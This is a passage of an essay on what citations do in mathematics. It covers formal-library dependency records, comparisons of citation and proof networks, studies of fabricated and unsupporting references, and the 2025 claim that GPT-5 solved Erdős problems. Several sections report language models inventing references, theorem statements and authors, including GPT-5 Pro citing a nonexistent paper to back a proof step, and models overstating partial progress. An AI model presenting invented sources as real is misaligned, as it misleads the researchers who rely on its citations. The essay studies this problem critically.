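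The record is complete, but much of it would be useless to a human reader. Lean inserts 74.2% of the dependencies automatically, so they don't appear in what the author typed. For example, a proof that $a + 0 = a$ depends on items that define "+" and "0" for the numbers in question. The second most used item in the library is the rule that everything equals itself, with 69,580 uses, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result in number theory, isn't in the top hundred. Mathematicians who plan a formal proof often draw a simpler diagram of the main steps first. For one small set of lemmas about lists, Li, Peng and colleagues compare a four-item diagram of this kind with the compiler's seven-item record.

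The references in an ordinary paper are much more selective. This helps readers understand the proof, but makes it harder to trace an error through a dependency that the author thought too obvious to mention.

Formal libraries also cover only part of mathematics. *TheoremGraph* (2026) collected the dependencies within 25 Lean libraries, and mathlib supplied 90.5% of the 388,105 items. Outside these libraries, mathematicians must rely on the references in papers. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof accepted by Lean shows that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms and the earlier results the proof uses. Even then, someone has to judge whether the statement means what its author intended and whether it is new.

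In mathlib, a proof that uses earlier theorems can't work without some record of which ones it uses, so the strong credit thesis is plainly false there. But the compiler doesn't need attributions, as we would expect if the more modest claim about names were true.

### Theorems compared with papers

If mathematicians cited only what their proofs depend on, a network of papers linked by citations might look much like a network of theorems linked by proofs. In *Societal citations undermine the function of the science reward system*, Li, Zeng and Fan (2025) compared the two. They took their theorems from Metamath, another formal library, and linked each theorem to those its proof uses. For the citations, they used one network of articles from 17 mathematics journals and another of papers on theoretical high-energy physics.

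| | Metamath theorems | Mathematics articles | Physics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the network | 26,426 | 39,028 | 27,400 |
| Links | 466,480 | 169,472 | 351,884 |
| Correlation between links made and links received | −0.325 | 0.148 | 0.353 |
| Clustering | 0.042 | 0.108 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between disruption and links received | 0.193 | 0.031 | −0.040 |

In the two networks of papers, those that cite more also tend to be cited more, but theorems whose proofs use more results tend to be used less. Clustering, which measures how often two items linked to the same item are also linked to each other, is lowest among the theorems. "Disruption", a measure of originality, is high when later work uses a result without also using that result's own sources. Its correlation with the number of links received is weak in all three networks, but highest for theorems. Li, Zeng and Fan conclude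 that citations given for social reasons have damaged the reward system that Merton described, in which more original work should receive more recognition.

They also built a model to estimate how many citations are social. Each simulated paper first cites an earlier paper on a related subject, which they count as a logical citation. It then cites each of that paper's neighbours in the network with probability $q$, and they count these citations as societal. To imitate the real networks, they set $q$ to 0 for the theorems, 0.028 for mathematics and 0.125 for physics. In the simulated mathematics network, 61% of the links were societal.

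This figure comes from a simulation, not from actual references, so it doesn't measure how mathematicians cite. A link counts as societal only because of how the simulation created it. A real author might cite both a theorem and one of its sources because the proof needs both, or because the source explains something readers will want to know. The division into logical and societal has no separate category for citations that help readers find things, so "societal" can't mean only "for credit".

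The two kinds of network also differ in ways that have little to do with social motives. Each item in the Metamath network is a single theorem or axiom, while a paper may contain a dozen theorems. Metamath's proof of Cauchy's mean value theorem has 158 steps and uses 67 other theorems, including elementary rules of logic that no journal article would cite. The mathematics network includes only citations between articles in the chosen journals, about four per article. This is a fraction of the average reference list that Dai and colleagues found, so the network probably omits most of what authors cited, including the books.

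A theorem network also probably doesn't show what a fair reward system would look like. The most used items in mathlib are mostly basic machinery, such as the rule that everything equals itself, which nobody would want to reward. The "syllogism" rule has a similar role in Metamath, a different library. The comparison supports a more limited conclusion, that citation networks and proof networks have different structures, so we can't treat a list of citations as a list of dependencies.

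Li, Zeng and Fan suggest that journals ask authors to list separately the "core references" that a paper can't do without. This seems worthwhile for mathematics, whatever one thinks of their model. In the example with the false result, such a list would have shown at once that paper D was unaffected. It would not have distinguished paper A from paper C, because they depend on different theorems in the same paper.

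That requires links between individual theorems. In *Connected Theorems*, Bérczi, Dong and colleagues (2025) extracted such links from about 102,000 published papers containing 1.88 million theorems, although they warn that some of the citation data is missing or inaccurate. To measure influence, they give a link between theorems in papers with no author in common a weight of 1, but a link within a single paper a weight of only 0.05, presumably because authors shouldn't gain much credit for citing themselves. The same data could be used to trace errors, but the weighting would have to be undone, because a false lemma undermines a theorem that relies on it just as much when both are in the same paper.

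### Writing the whole proof out

A defender of the credit thesis can reply that dependency citations only save space. If authors wrote every proof out in full from the axioms, there would be no missing steps to take on trust, and citations would be needed only for credit. This is right as a claim about what is possible in principle. Geist and colleagues mention the traditional view that reliance on testimony can always be removed in this way, and formal libraries come close to doing it.

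In practice, citations shorten proofs enormously. Without them, a paper that used Almgren's theorem would have to include his 1,728 pages, along with proofs of the results he cites. The unit distance proof, with its 1.2 million lines of Lean, gives an idea of how long a fully expanded proof can be, although it is an unusual case and Lean requires more detail than a human reader needs.

Writing a proof out in full doesn't get rid of references either, unless we also ban references to its own earlier parts. Suppose each theorem in a chain uses the previous one twice. If we replace every use with a complete copy of the proof, the number of copies of the first proof doubles at each stage, and after 30 stages there are $2^{30}$, more than a billion. Metamath, whose theorems form 291 layers above the axioms, avoids this growth by proving each theorem once and referring to it by a label afterwards.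 These labels serve the same purpose as the words "Theorem 4.2", though the defender can fairly say that they needn't name anyone.

Copying proofs without citing them would also make errors harder to correct. Suppose that fifty authors each copied Okafor's proof into their papers without citing it, and somebody then found a mistake in the original. Each copy would look like the author's own argument, so somebody would have to find the mistake in every paper separately, whereas if the papers had cited Okafor, a search for those citations would turn up all fifty. Readers also wouldn't know that several experts had already examined the argument. The defender can still reply that a numbered label would link the fifty papers as well as Okafor's name does, and this argument doesn't refute that.

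## References that do not exist or do not say what is claimed

The proof about tame graphs relies on a reference to Theorem 4.2 of Okafor (1987), which could go wrong in four ways.

| What is wrong | Example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Okafor never wrote the paper | A search for the title |
| The work exists, but the details are wrong | The paper came out in 1978 | A comparison with a database's record of the paper |
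| The work exists, but the theorem does not | The paper has no Theorem 4.2 | A look inside the paper |
| The theorem exists, but does not support the step | Theorem 4.2 covers only connected graphs, and $G$ may not be connected | A reader who understands both the theorem and the proof |

A fabricated reference cites a work that doesn't exist, or a theorem that doesn't appear in the real work cited. An unsupporting reference cites a real work that doesn't establish the claim it is cited for.

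Checking a reference's title, authors and date against a bibliographic database can expose an invented paper or a wrong year. But somebody has to read the source to find out whether it contains Theorem 4.2 and whether the theorem applies to $G$.

Even a search for a title gives many false alarms. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The software flagged 2,530 references whose titles had no close match. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month searching for them by hand and found that 1,301 were valid. Another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

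A search can also succeed when it shouldn't. Google Scholar lists an article about detecting malicious changes to computer chips, because a group of researchers has cited it. Xu and colleagues couldn't find the article anywhere, and its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal. (They suspect that some references of this kind point to internal documents that outsiders can't see.)

### How common fabricated references are

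After the manual search, Xu and colleagues were left with 739 invalid references, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Chatbots can't explain all of them, because one paper at a 2022 security conference, held before ChatGPT came out, cites a 2021 conference paper that isn't in that conference's proceedings.

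Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, allowed for such errors when they tried to match 111 million references, from 2.5 million papers in four large repositories, to real titles. They took the ordinary error rate to be the share they couldn't match before language models were widely used, and treated any later rise above it as a sign of fabrication. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main site where mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review. It was 0.27% in a sample of peer-reviewed biomedical papers and 1.91% in a repository for the social sciences. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four repositories gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

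Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. This suggests that many authors accept some of a language model's suggestions without checking them, rather than that a few submit papers full of invented sources. The true numbers may be higher, because Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently, so an invented title that had spread from paper to paper could pass.

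Two studies of single fields also found a sharp rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language processing conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main annual symposium on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 17 came from seven papers, so the problem is still rare.

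None of this gives a reliable figure for mathematics. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data include mathematics papers, but they warn that their matching may be less accurate for heavily mathematical documents. They found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences, where researchers also seem to use language models more for writing.

Experiments in which researchers asked a model for references and checked them found much higher percentages. According to Zhao and colleagues, experiments published from 2023 to 2025 found that between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references were fabricated. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, the newest from September 2025, for lists of 10 to 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. Fabrication rates ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model, with GPT-5 at 51%. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because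 newer models have replaced those tested and because asking for 30 references on a broad subject encourages padding, unlike asking for the source of one theorem.

How a tool produces its references also matters. Aaron Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references from AI search tools and found that the tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that letting a model search online made no consistent difference. The two findings are compatible if the verification by code is what helps, since a model that can search can still write a title that its search never returned. Tay adds that the AI search tools still make small errors in citation details and cite real papers for claims those papers don't support.

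References that do not support the claims they are cited for are an old problem. Samsonau cites a 2017 review by Mogull, which pooled 15 studies and put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%. In most of these errors, the source did not support the statement, contradicted it, or was unrelated to it. One likely cause is that authors copy references from other papers. In 2003, Simkin and Roychowdhury traced how misprints spread through reference lists and estimated that authors copy 70–90% of citations without reading the original. Neither figure is specific to mathematics, but they suggest that unsupporting references, which a study that checks only titles will miss, may be far more common than fabricated ones.

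### Penalties

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked what a language model wrote. His examples included hallucinated references. According to ETV Bharat (2026), one offence is enough, but a moderator has to flag the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and readers' complaints to find suspect papers. arXiv doesn't forbid authors to use AI.

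Dietterich's reason, as 404 Media quotes it, was that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". This has little to do with credit. An invented reference in an introduction may leave every proof intact, but it suggests that the authors didn't check the rest of the paper either. That warning is of some use to readers of mathematics, because referees rarely check a paper line by line.

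Some academics objected to the rule. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the economist James Miller, who asked what would happen if one author couldn't verify a citation because it concerned technical material that only a co-author understood. An author can check that a paper exists without understanding it, and the rule's own example is references that don't exist. Miller's objection would be a serious problem for a rule against references that don't support the claims they are cited for, because in mathematics one author often can't judge whether a theorem from another field applies. Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI, complained that the penalty is too harsh for a single careless mistake.

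Enforcing the rule will be hard, as research integrity experts warn in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues had access to nearly 31,000 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected before the rule was announced. By August 2025, fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references still got past moderation, since moderators don't systematically audit reference lists. Peer review also missed most of the fabricated references in a group of biology preprints, 85.3% of which were still there when journals published the papers.

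Conferences and publishers have mostly issued guidelines and disclosure rules. Xu and colleagues mention that the chairs of ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, warned authors about fabricated citations, and that *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE require authors to say when they have used AI. Readers can't learn from a disclosure whether a reference is real, and some authors may not disclose their use of AI at all. Samsonau cites an analysis of four supercomputing conferences that required disclosure, which found that no author complied. He also cites a company that found 100 fabricated citations in papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, each of which had passed three to five reviewers. This is less surprising given that 76.7% of the reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey said they didn't check references thoroughly.

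All these rules work best against errors that a database lookup can find. A mathematician who cites a theorem that isn't in the named paper, or that needs a condition the proof doesn't meet, can plausibly call it an honest mistake.

### Citations inside machine-written proofs

Errors that a lookup misses are especially dangerous in proofs. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate language models plan, write and check proofs of research-level statements. Without a dedicated citation checker, strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, made errors in "a high percentage" of their citations, though the paper gives no exact rate. The models invented theorem statements, credited results to the wrong sources, gave web addresses that led nowhere, and cited real sources that didn't contain the claim.

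An and colleagues therefore require the model that writes the proof to state each cited theorem exactly, say where it comes from, and show that its conditions hold. A separate model then checks that

1. the web address works,
2. the title and authors match,
3. the statement is where the proof says it is,
4. the wording matches the source, and
5. the proof applies the theorem correctly, with all its conditions satisfied.

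A database lookup could perform the first two checks. The next two would expose an invented or misquoted theorem, and the last would expose a reference that does not support the claim it is cited for. If Okafor's theorem covered only connected graphs, the proof about tame graphs would pass every check except the last.

An and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributed by removing parts and rerunning two problems in probability. Without the required format, the model sometimes misstated a cited theorem so badly that the argument failed. In other attempts the argument was right, but the explanation had too little detail for an expert to verify easily. Without the citation checker, one attempt based a key step on a theorem that appears only in unpublished research notes. The model hadn't invented this theorem, which may well be true, but readers couldn't confirm it.

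Two problems are too few to show how much a citation checker helps in general. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, the whole system accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. These figures don't show how many good proofs the system rejected, or how many bad ones the citation checks caught.

Having a definite text to compare with the proof probably helps the checker. When Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked only which were valid, the models averaged 38% correct, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Those models were older, but their task was also vaguer.

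In *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test whether models can find the right citation, which is harder than checking one. They collected 860 places in published proofs where an author seems to have cited a theorem to get from one step to the next, and chose 200 of them as a test set, 40 from each of five areas of mathematics. A model is given the paper's setup and the last few passages before the citation, and has to find a source and state a theorem from it that fills the gap. Any suitable source counts, even if the original author didn't cite it.

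An answer must pass two tests, which Lyu and colleagues call grounding and sufficiency. The source has to contain the theorem, and the theorem has to be enough to justify the step. In one algebra problem, the proof needed a "gluing" property of Steinberg groups, for which the original author had cited a 1983 paper by Tulenbaev. The theorem that Lyu and colleagues recorded as a model answer holds when a number $\ell$ is at least 4. If a proof needed the case $\ell = 3$, the same theorem would be grounded but not sufficient.

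The best model passed both tests in 14 of the 200 cases (7.0%). The grounding rates were substantially higher, so the models often found real theorems in real papers, but the theorems didn't do what the proof needed. In this setting, that is a bigger problem than fabricated references.

The 7% figure comes from a test in which every model had to use the same restricted search system instead of browsing the web freely, and had no human partner to reject a bad suggestion. It therefore doesn't measure what a mathematician can get from current AI tools. Grounding shows only that the source states a theorem, not that the theorem is true.

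### Gowers and the missing paper

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had a more encouraging experience. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), he reports that GPT-5 rarely invented references when he asked where a definition or observation might appear in the literature. Even the invented ones sometimes led him to real and useful papers.

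In his main example, he wanted to know whether a certain set of functions was compact, which would have helped him prove that a sequence converged. He first asked GPT-5 a simpler version of the question, and it quickly produced a proof that relied on the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had never heard of. The name alone, without a paper or page number, was enough for him to look the lemma up online and find that it existed.

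The later version caused more trouble. GPT-5 Pro gave a convincing-looking proof, but one step relied on a "semigroup version" of a known theorem, Hardy's uncertainty principle, without stating that version. When Gowers asked for details, it cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to an author who had written on closely related subjects. After he complained that he couldn't find the paper, it cited a real one, with the wrong authors' names, that as far as Gowers could tell contained exactly the result he wanted.

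This is one expert's account of a few conversations with a 2025 model, so it can't show how often models invent references. It also doesn't contradict the 51% that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-5, because Gowers was asking about particular results. Much depended on Gowers himself, who noticed that the step needed support, tried to find the first paper, and refused to accept the proof when he couldn't. A more hurried author might have published it with the invented reference.

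### What a fabricated reference damages

Suppose a language model wrote the proof about tame graphs and invented Okafor, the 1987 paper and the bound. The step that relies on the bound is unsupported, so the proof doesn't establish the theorem. But no real mathematician has lost credit, because nobody ever proved the bound. The harm to the proof therefore can't be a loss of credit, which is a serious problem for the strong credit thesis.

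In real cases, fabricated references often affect credit. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in them were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match an actual researcher. When they did match, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than the people named in comparable real references. So the undeserved credit tends to go to people who are already prominent. A fabricated reference can also replace a genuine one. If Gowers had published the first reference he was given, the author named in it would have received credit that belonged to somebody else. But one case in which nobody loses credit and the proof still fails is enough for the argument, and the invented Okafor is such a case.

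The credit thesis can explain well why we blame the author, but not why the proof fails. Its defenders can say that the author gained credit dishonestly, by inventing a reference to feign knowledge of the literature. But if the author proves the bound in full and adds the invented reference just for show, the pretence is the same and the proof is fine. If the author instead relies on the reference but admits that it came from a language model and that nobody has checked it, the step is still unsupported, even though the author is no longer pretending.

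False entries can also distort citation counts. Xu and colleagues found one invalid entry in 16 papers, and Google Scholar listed it with 220 citations. But an invented reference distorts the counts just as much in an introduction as in the middle of a proof, and it leaves a gap in the argument only in the proof. If no database indexed the manuscript, an invented reference in a proof wouldn't affect the counts, but the proof would still fail.

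A better reply is that the proof needs an argument for the bound, not a citation. A specialist may be able to prove the bound if it is true, and no reference can make it true if it is false. This reply is only partly right. The step in Gowers's proof seems to have been correct even while its only reference was invented, but he had no good reason to be sure of it until he found the real paper. That paper gave him an argument he could read, which the invented reference could not. The strong credit thesis cannot account for this benefit to checking.

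Fabricated references can also make results harder to find. If Petrov's 1979 paper were invented, the proof would be unaffected, but readers would believe that the theorem was decades old and might waste days looking for a proof by induction that nobody wrote. The author who cited the paper would be the person most likely to lose credit.

None of this refutes the more modest claim that names only assign credit, while references that locate a paper let readers trace results. The reference that finally helped Gowers gave the wrong authors' names, but he could still use the paper.

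## The October 2025 claim about ten Erdős problems

When GPT-5 was announced to have solved ten open Erdős problems, papers with the solutions already existed, but Bloom's site had no references to them. This is the opposite of a fabricated reference, which cites a paper that does not exist.

### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

The episode began with problem 339, a question about sums of whole numbers. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page on Bloom's site, and the model found a paper that answered it on the first attempt. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted about this on X. According to eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he wrote that the model had "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Bubeck put the first "solved" in quotation marks,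 so his post would have been hard to mistake for a claim of new mathematics.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who works at Harvard University and OpenAI, went on to ask GPT-5 about every problem the site listed as open. Later that week, Sellke posted that it had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made "significant partial progress" on eleven others. The word "progress" was generous, because the partial results also came from existing papers. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

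Sellke's phrase "listed as open" accurately described the contents of a website, but Weil's "previously unsolved" was false because it meant that no mathematician had a solution. The Decoder criticises Weil's phrase "found solutions" as ambiguous, since one can find a solution by looking it up or by working it out. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* took it to mean that GPT-5 had worked the solutions out. The words "previously unsolved" allow only that reading, since nobody can look up the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Weil was also wrong that the problems had all been open for decades. Erdős and two co-authors posed at least one of them, problem 1043, in 1958, and Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961.

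Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references "that I personally was unaware of", and that a problem's open status meant only that he knew of no paper solving it, as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the claim "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. Bloom also praised the model's ability to search the literature, which he thought was "already useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration.

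By Sawhney and Sellke's account, they had asked GPT-5 to look for existing solutions, and it gave them references to the papers. Weil, not the model, presented the results as new. Some of the criticism went too far in blaming the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

Sawhney and Sellke described the searches in November 2025, in their chapter of the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. Each prompt contained a link to a problem's page, or a screenshot of it, and an instruction to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the site listed the problem as "open". They ran many queries in parallel and used GPT-5 to filter the responses. They list ten problems whose published solutions the site had missed, although for problem 883 this covers only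 the second of two parts. They list another ten with noteworthy partial results, but the number in the October posts was eleven. The eleventh may have been problem 1041, because they separately mention correcting a misprint in its statement, but this is a guess. They also settled problem 848, which isn't one of the first ten, with the help of a new idea from GPT-5 and earlier suggestions from three people on the site's forum.

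Sawhney and Sellke say that the references were generally accurate and that they never saw GPT-5 falsely report finding a correct one, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. Like Gowers, they were asking about particular results, and the filtering may have removed some weak answers before they saw them. However, Sellke worked for OpenAI, and the chapter gives no count of the leads that failed.

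### What "open" meant on Bloom's site

At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. The searches had therefore changed the status of about one in seventy open problems. The share with forgotten solutions was probably higher, because GPT-5 may have missed some.

Bloom did not present the list as complete. In a disclaimer on each open problem, he says that the label reflects his current belief and asks readers to search the literature before they spend significant effort on a solution. In the FAQ on Erdős Problems, he admits that the database isn't up to date and warns, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". This wording comes from copies of the site made in December 2025 and later, so he may have strengthened it after the episode, but it is consistent with what he wrote in October.

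"Open" could mean that Bloom knows of no solution, that somebody has looked for a solution and failed to find one, or that nobody has ever solved the problem. Sawhney and Sellke understand the label in practice as something closer to the second meaning. They say it roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet without success. In his post, Weil treated the first meaning as if it were the third. Bloom can establish the first by reporting what he knows, but to establish the third he would have to rule out a solution in any journal, in any language.

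Since the episode, the label has depended on more than one person's knowledge. Bloom, Tao and others started posting searches in which GPT-5 and other models had failed to find a solution, and Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that the literature probably doesn't contain one. In February 2026, Bloom wrote on the Lean Zulip that the status now comes from a wiki that others can edit, though he still decides whether a problem appears in green or red.

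### Why the solutions had been missed

Problem 339 is about additive bases. A set of whole numbers is an additive basis of order $r$ if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most $r$ of its members, with repeats allowed. The squares are a basis of order 4, because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Some of these sums need repeats, such as $7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1$. The question is whether, for any basis of order $r$, the sums of exactly $r$ different members must include at least some fixed positive fraction of the numbers up to $N$, for every large $N$.

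In 2003, *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, by Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne, proved that they must. Its title names Erdős, and its abstract mentions the book by Erdős and Ronald Graham that contains the question, so the solution did point back to the problem. Getting from the problem to the solution was much harder. The book is about 100 pages long, lists many other problems, and has been cited roughly 700 times. At ten seconds per title, a reader could get through a list of the citing works in about two hours, and would probably stop at this one, but would have to start without knowing that there was anything to find. Before Sawhney's search, people had discussed problem 339 on the site's forum without finding the paper.

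Problem 515 is about entire functions, the functions of a complex number $z$ that a single power series describes everywhere. Polynomials are entire, and so is $e^z$. Erdős asked in 1961 whether every entire function $f$ that isn't a polynomial has a path to infinity along which

$$\int |f(z)|^{-\lambda}\,|dz|$$

is finite for every $\lambda > 0$. In other words, $|f|$ has to grow quickly enough along the path to make even its small powers summable. For $e^z$ we can take the positive real axis, where the integral is $\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\,dx = 1/\lambda$. The polynomial $f(z) = z$ shows why Erdős excluded polynomials, because $\int_1^\infty x^{-\lambda}\,dx$ is infinite whenever $\lambda \leq 1$, and no other path to infinity does better.

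The answer is yes, and it follows from a more general theorem in *On the growth of subharmonic functions along paths* (Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman, 1984). A function $u$ is subharmonic if its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. (Sawhney and Sellke's chapter states this inequality the wrong way round.) Suppose that the maximum of $u$ on the circle of radius $r$ grows faster than any multiple of $\log r$. Huber had already proved that for each $\lambda$ there is a path along which the integral of $e^{-\lambda u}$ is finite. Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman proved that a single path works for every $\lambda$. Erdős's question is the case $u = \log|f|$, which is subharmonic, because then $e^{-\lambda u} = |f|^{-\lambda}$.

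A search for Erdős's name would not have turned up this paper, because Lewis and colleagues never mention him. They say they are solving a problem from Walter Hayman's 1967 list. A search for the integral in Erdős's form would probably have failed too, since their theorem has $u$ where he has $f$. They mention the case $u = \log|f|$ only to say that Zhang had already proved it for functions of finite order, a condition that limits how fast $f$ can grow.

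The paper's theorem answers the question only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows the value minus infinity, because $\log|f|$ is minus infinity where $f$ is zero. Sawhney and Sellke say that GPT-5 pointed out the passages that made the intended definition clear.

GPT-5 later found that the connection was already recorded on page 27 of *Research Problems in Function Theory* (2018), a 256-page update of Hayman's list. Each problem in this survey has a note on any later progress. For example, the note under another of Erdős's questions, about entire functions that match up two given sets of points, cites a paper by Barth and Schneider that constructs such functions. Many of the notes read only "No progress on this problem has been reported to us", which, like "open" on Bloom's site, is a claim about what the editors know.

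Problem 1043 was the hardest to spot. Let $f$ be a polynomial whose leading coefficient is 1, and let $E$ be the set of complex numbers $z$ with $|f(z)| \leq 1$. The problem is whether there is always a line on which the projection, or shadow, of $E$ has length at most 2. If $f(z) = z^n$, then $E$ is a disc of radius 1 and every shadow has length 2. If $f(z) = z^2 - 1$, then $E$ is a figure of eight lying on its side, and its shadow on the vertical axis has length 1.

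These examples suggest a yes, but the answer is no. Pommerenke's counterexample comes from a five-pointed star. Suppose five segments of length $4^{1/5} \approx 1.32$ meet at a point, equally spaced. The shortest shadow of this star is

$$4^{1/5}(1 + \cos 36^\circ) \approx 2.387.$$

The star isn't one of the sets $E$, but Pommerenke had a theorem for approximating sets of this kind by sets $E$. He concluded that there is a polynomial for which every shadow is longer than 2.386.

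All of this takes up one sentence, between two theorems, in Pommerenke's 1961 paper. For the star, the sentence relies on an earlier paper he wrote in German, which contains the main argument. Erdős and his co-authors had posed the question along with 15 others, and the 1961 paper solved several of them. Sawhney and Sellke report that many people overlooked the solution to this one, including the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, a database of reviews that mathematicians use to search the literature. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

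For problem 750, GPT-5 found only a partial result, and it had to add a step of its own. The problem is about graphs that no finite number of colours can colour without giving the same colour to both ends of some edge. For a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, we want such a graph in which any $m$ vertices include at least $(\frac12 - \varepsilon)m$ with no edges between them. A 1982 paper proves something slightly different, that there is such a graph in which any $m$ vertices include a bipartite subgraph on at least $(1 - \varepsilon)m$ of them. This means that we can delete at most $\varepsilon m$ vertices and split the rest into two sides, with every remaining edge running from one side to the other. There are no edges within a side, and the larger side has at least

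$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)m}{2} = \left(\frac12 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)m$$

vertices, which is more than we need. With $m = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for instance, at least 980 vertices remain after the deletion. The larger side has at least 490 of them, and we only needed 480.

Sawhney and Sellke say that GPT-5 made this deduction during its search, without extra prompting. The deduction is easy once one has the paper, but a keyword search engine can't make it.

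### Following references and searching by content

In all these cases the authors had published a proof, but there was no recorded link from the problem to the solution, at least where people looked. A paper that poses a problem can't cite a solution that doesn't exist yet, so Erdős and Graham could not have cited a paper from 2003. A later paper can cite their book, and a citation index can then list everything that cites it. Someone still has to read the list and record which work solves which problem, as the editors of surveys do and as Bloom does on his site.

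A link can fail at any of these stages. Lewis and colleagues didn't cite Erdős, so an index of works citing his 1961 paper would leave theirs out. Hegyvári and colleagues did cite the book, but an index lists their paper among hundreds of others. For problem 1043, mathematicians had found the right paper and knew that it solved related problems, but they still missed the sentence, even though it ends with a reference to a "Problem 10a" that appears to be problem 1043. A citation index wouldn't show this, since the two papers were already linked. Readers needed a link from the problem to the sentence.

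According to Sawhney and Sellke, mathematicians who search the literature usually follow long chains of references or try to guess the right phrase, but with GPT-5 they could simply enter the statement. This search succeeds if the model links the question to a theorem that answers it, even if the two are worded differently and neither author cited the other. It can therefore find a paper like that of Lewis and colleagues, which someone following references from Erdős might never reach.

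Searching by content requires the mathematical judgement to recognise an answer, and that judgement can go wrong, as the question about $\log|f|$ shows. In a good survey, the editors have already made the judgement, and readers can see who they are. Once one person has made the effort to record a link, everybody else can use it, whereas each new person has to repeat a search by content unless somebody writes down the results.

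### What a missing link costs

Problem 490 shows what can happen when a mathematician doesn't have the link. Let $A$ and $B$ be sets of whole numbers up to $N$ such that the products of a number from $A$ and a number from $B$ are all different. Erdős conjectured that there are at most a constant times $N^2/\log N$ of these products. An example on Bloom's page, which Prime Reboot reproduces, shows that only the constant in this bound could be improved. Let $A$ contain the numbers up to $N/2$, and let $B$ contain the primes between $N/2$ and $N$. For $N = 20$, these are the numbers from 1 to 10 and the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19. They give 40 products, all different because each is divisible by exactly one of the four primes. For large $N$, there are about $N^2/(4\log N)$ products.

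As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on this conjecture and described it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found that Endre Szemerédi had proved it in 1976, in a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős".

This title's attribution is correct, but it hardly helps anyone find the result, because Erdős posed well over a thousand problems. The title that Hegyvári and colleagues chose also mentions restricted addition, which helps a reader much more. So the two titles offer some support for the modest claim that names assign credit while other parts of a citation help readers find results. Erdős's name does narrow the search a little, though.

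Other publications had recorded the link. A review of Erdős's *Extremal problems in number theory* (1972) states the conjecture in full and says that Szemerédi had recently settled it. Erdős and Szemerédi (1976) gave a simple proof of the result, which they called Szemerédi's theorem. But a student who knew only the problem wouldn't have known to look in either place.

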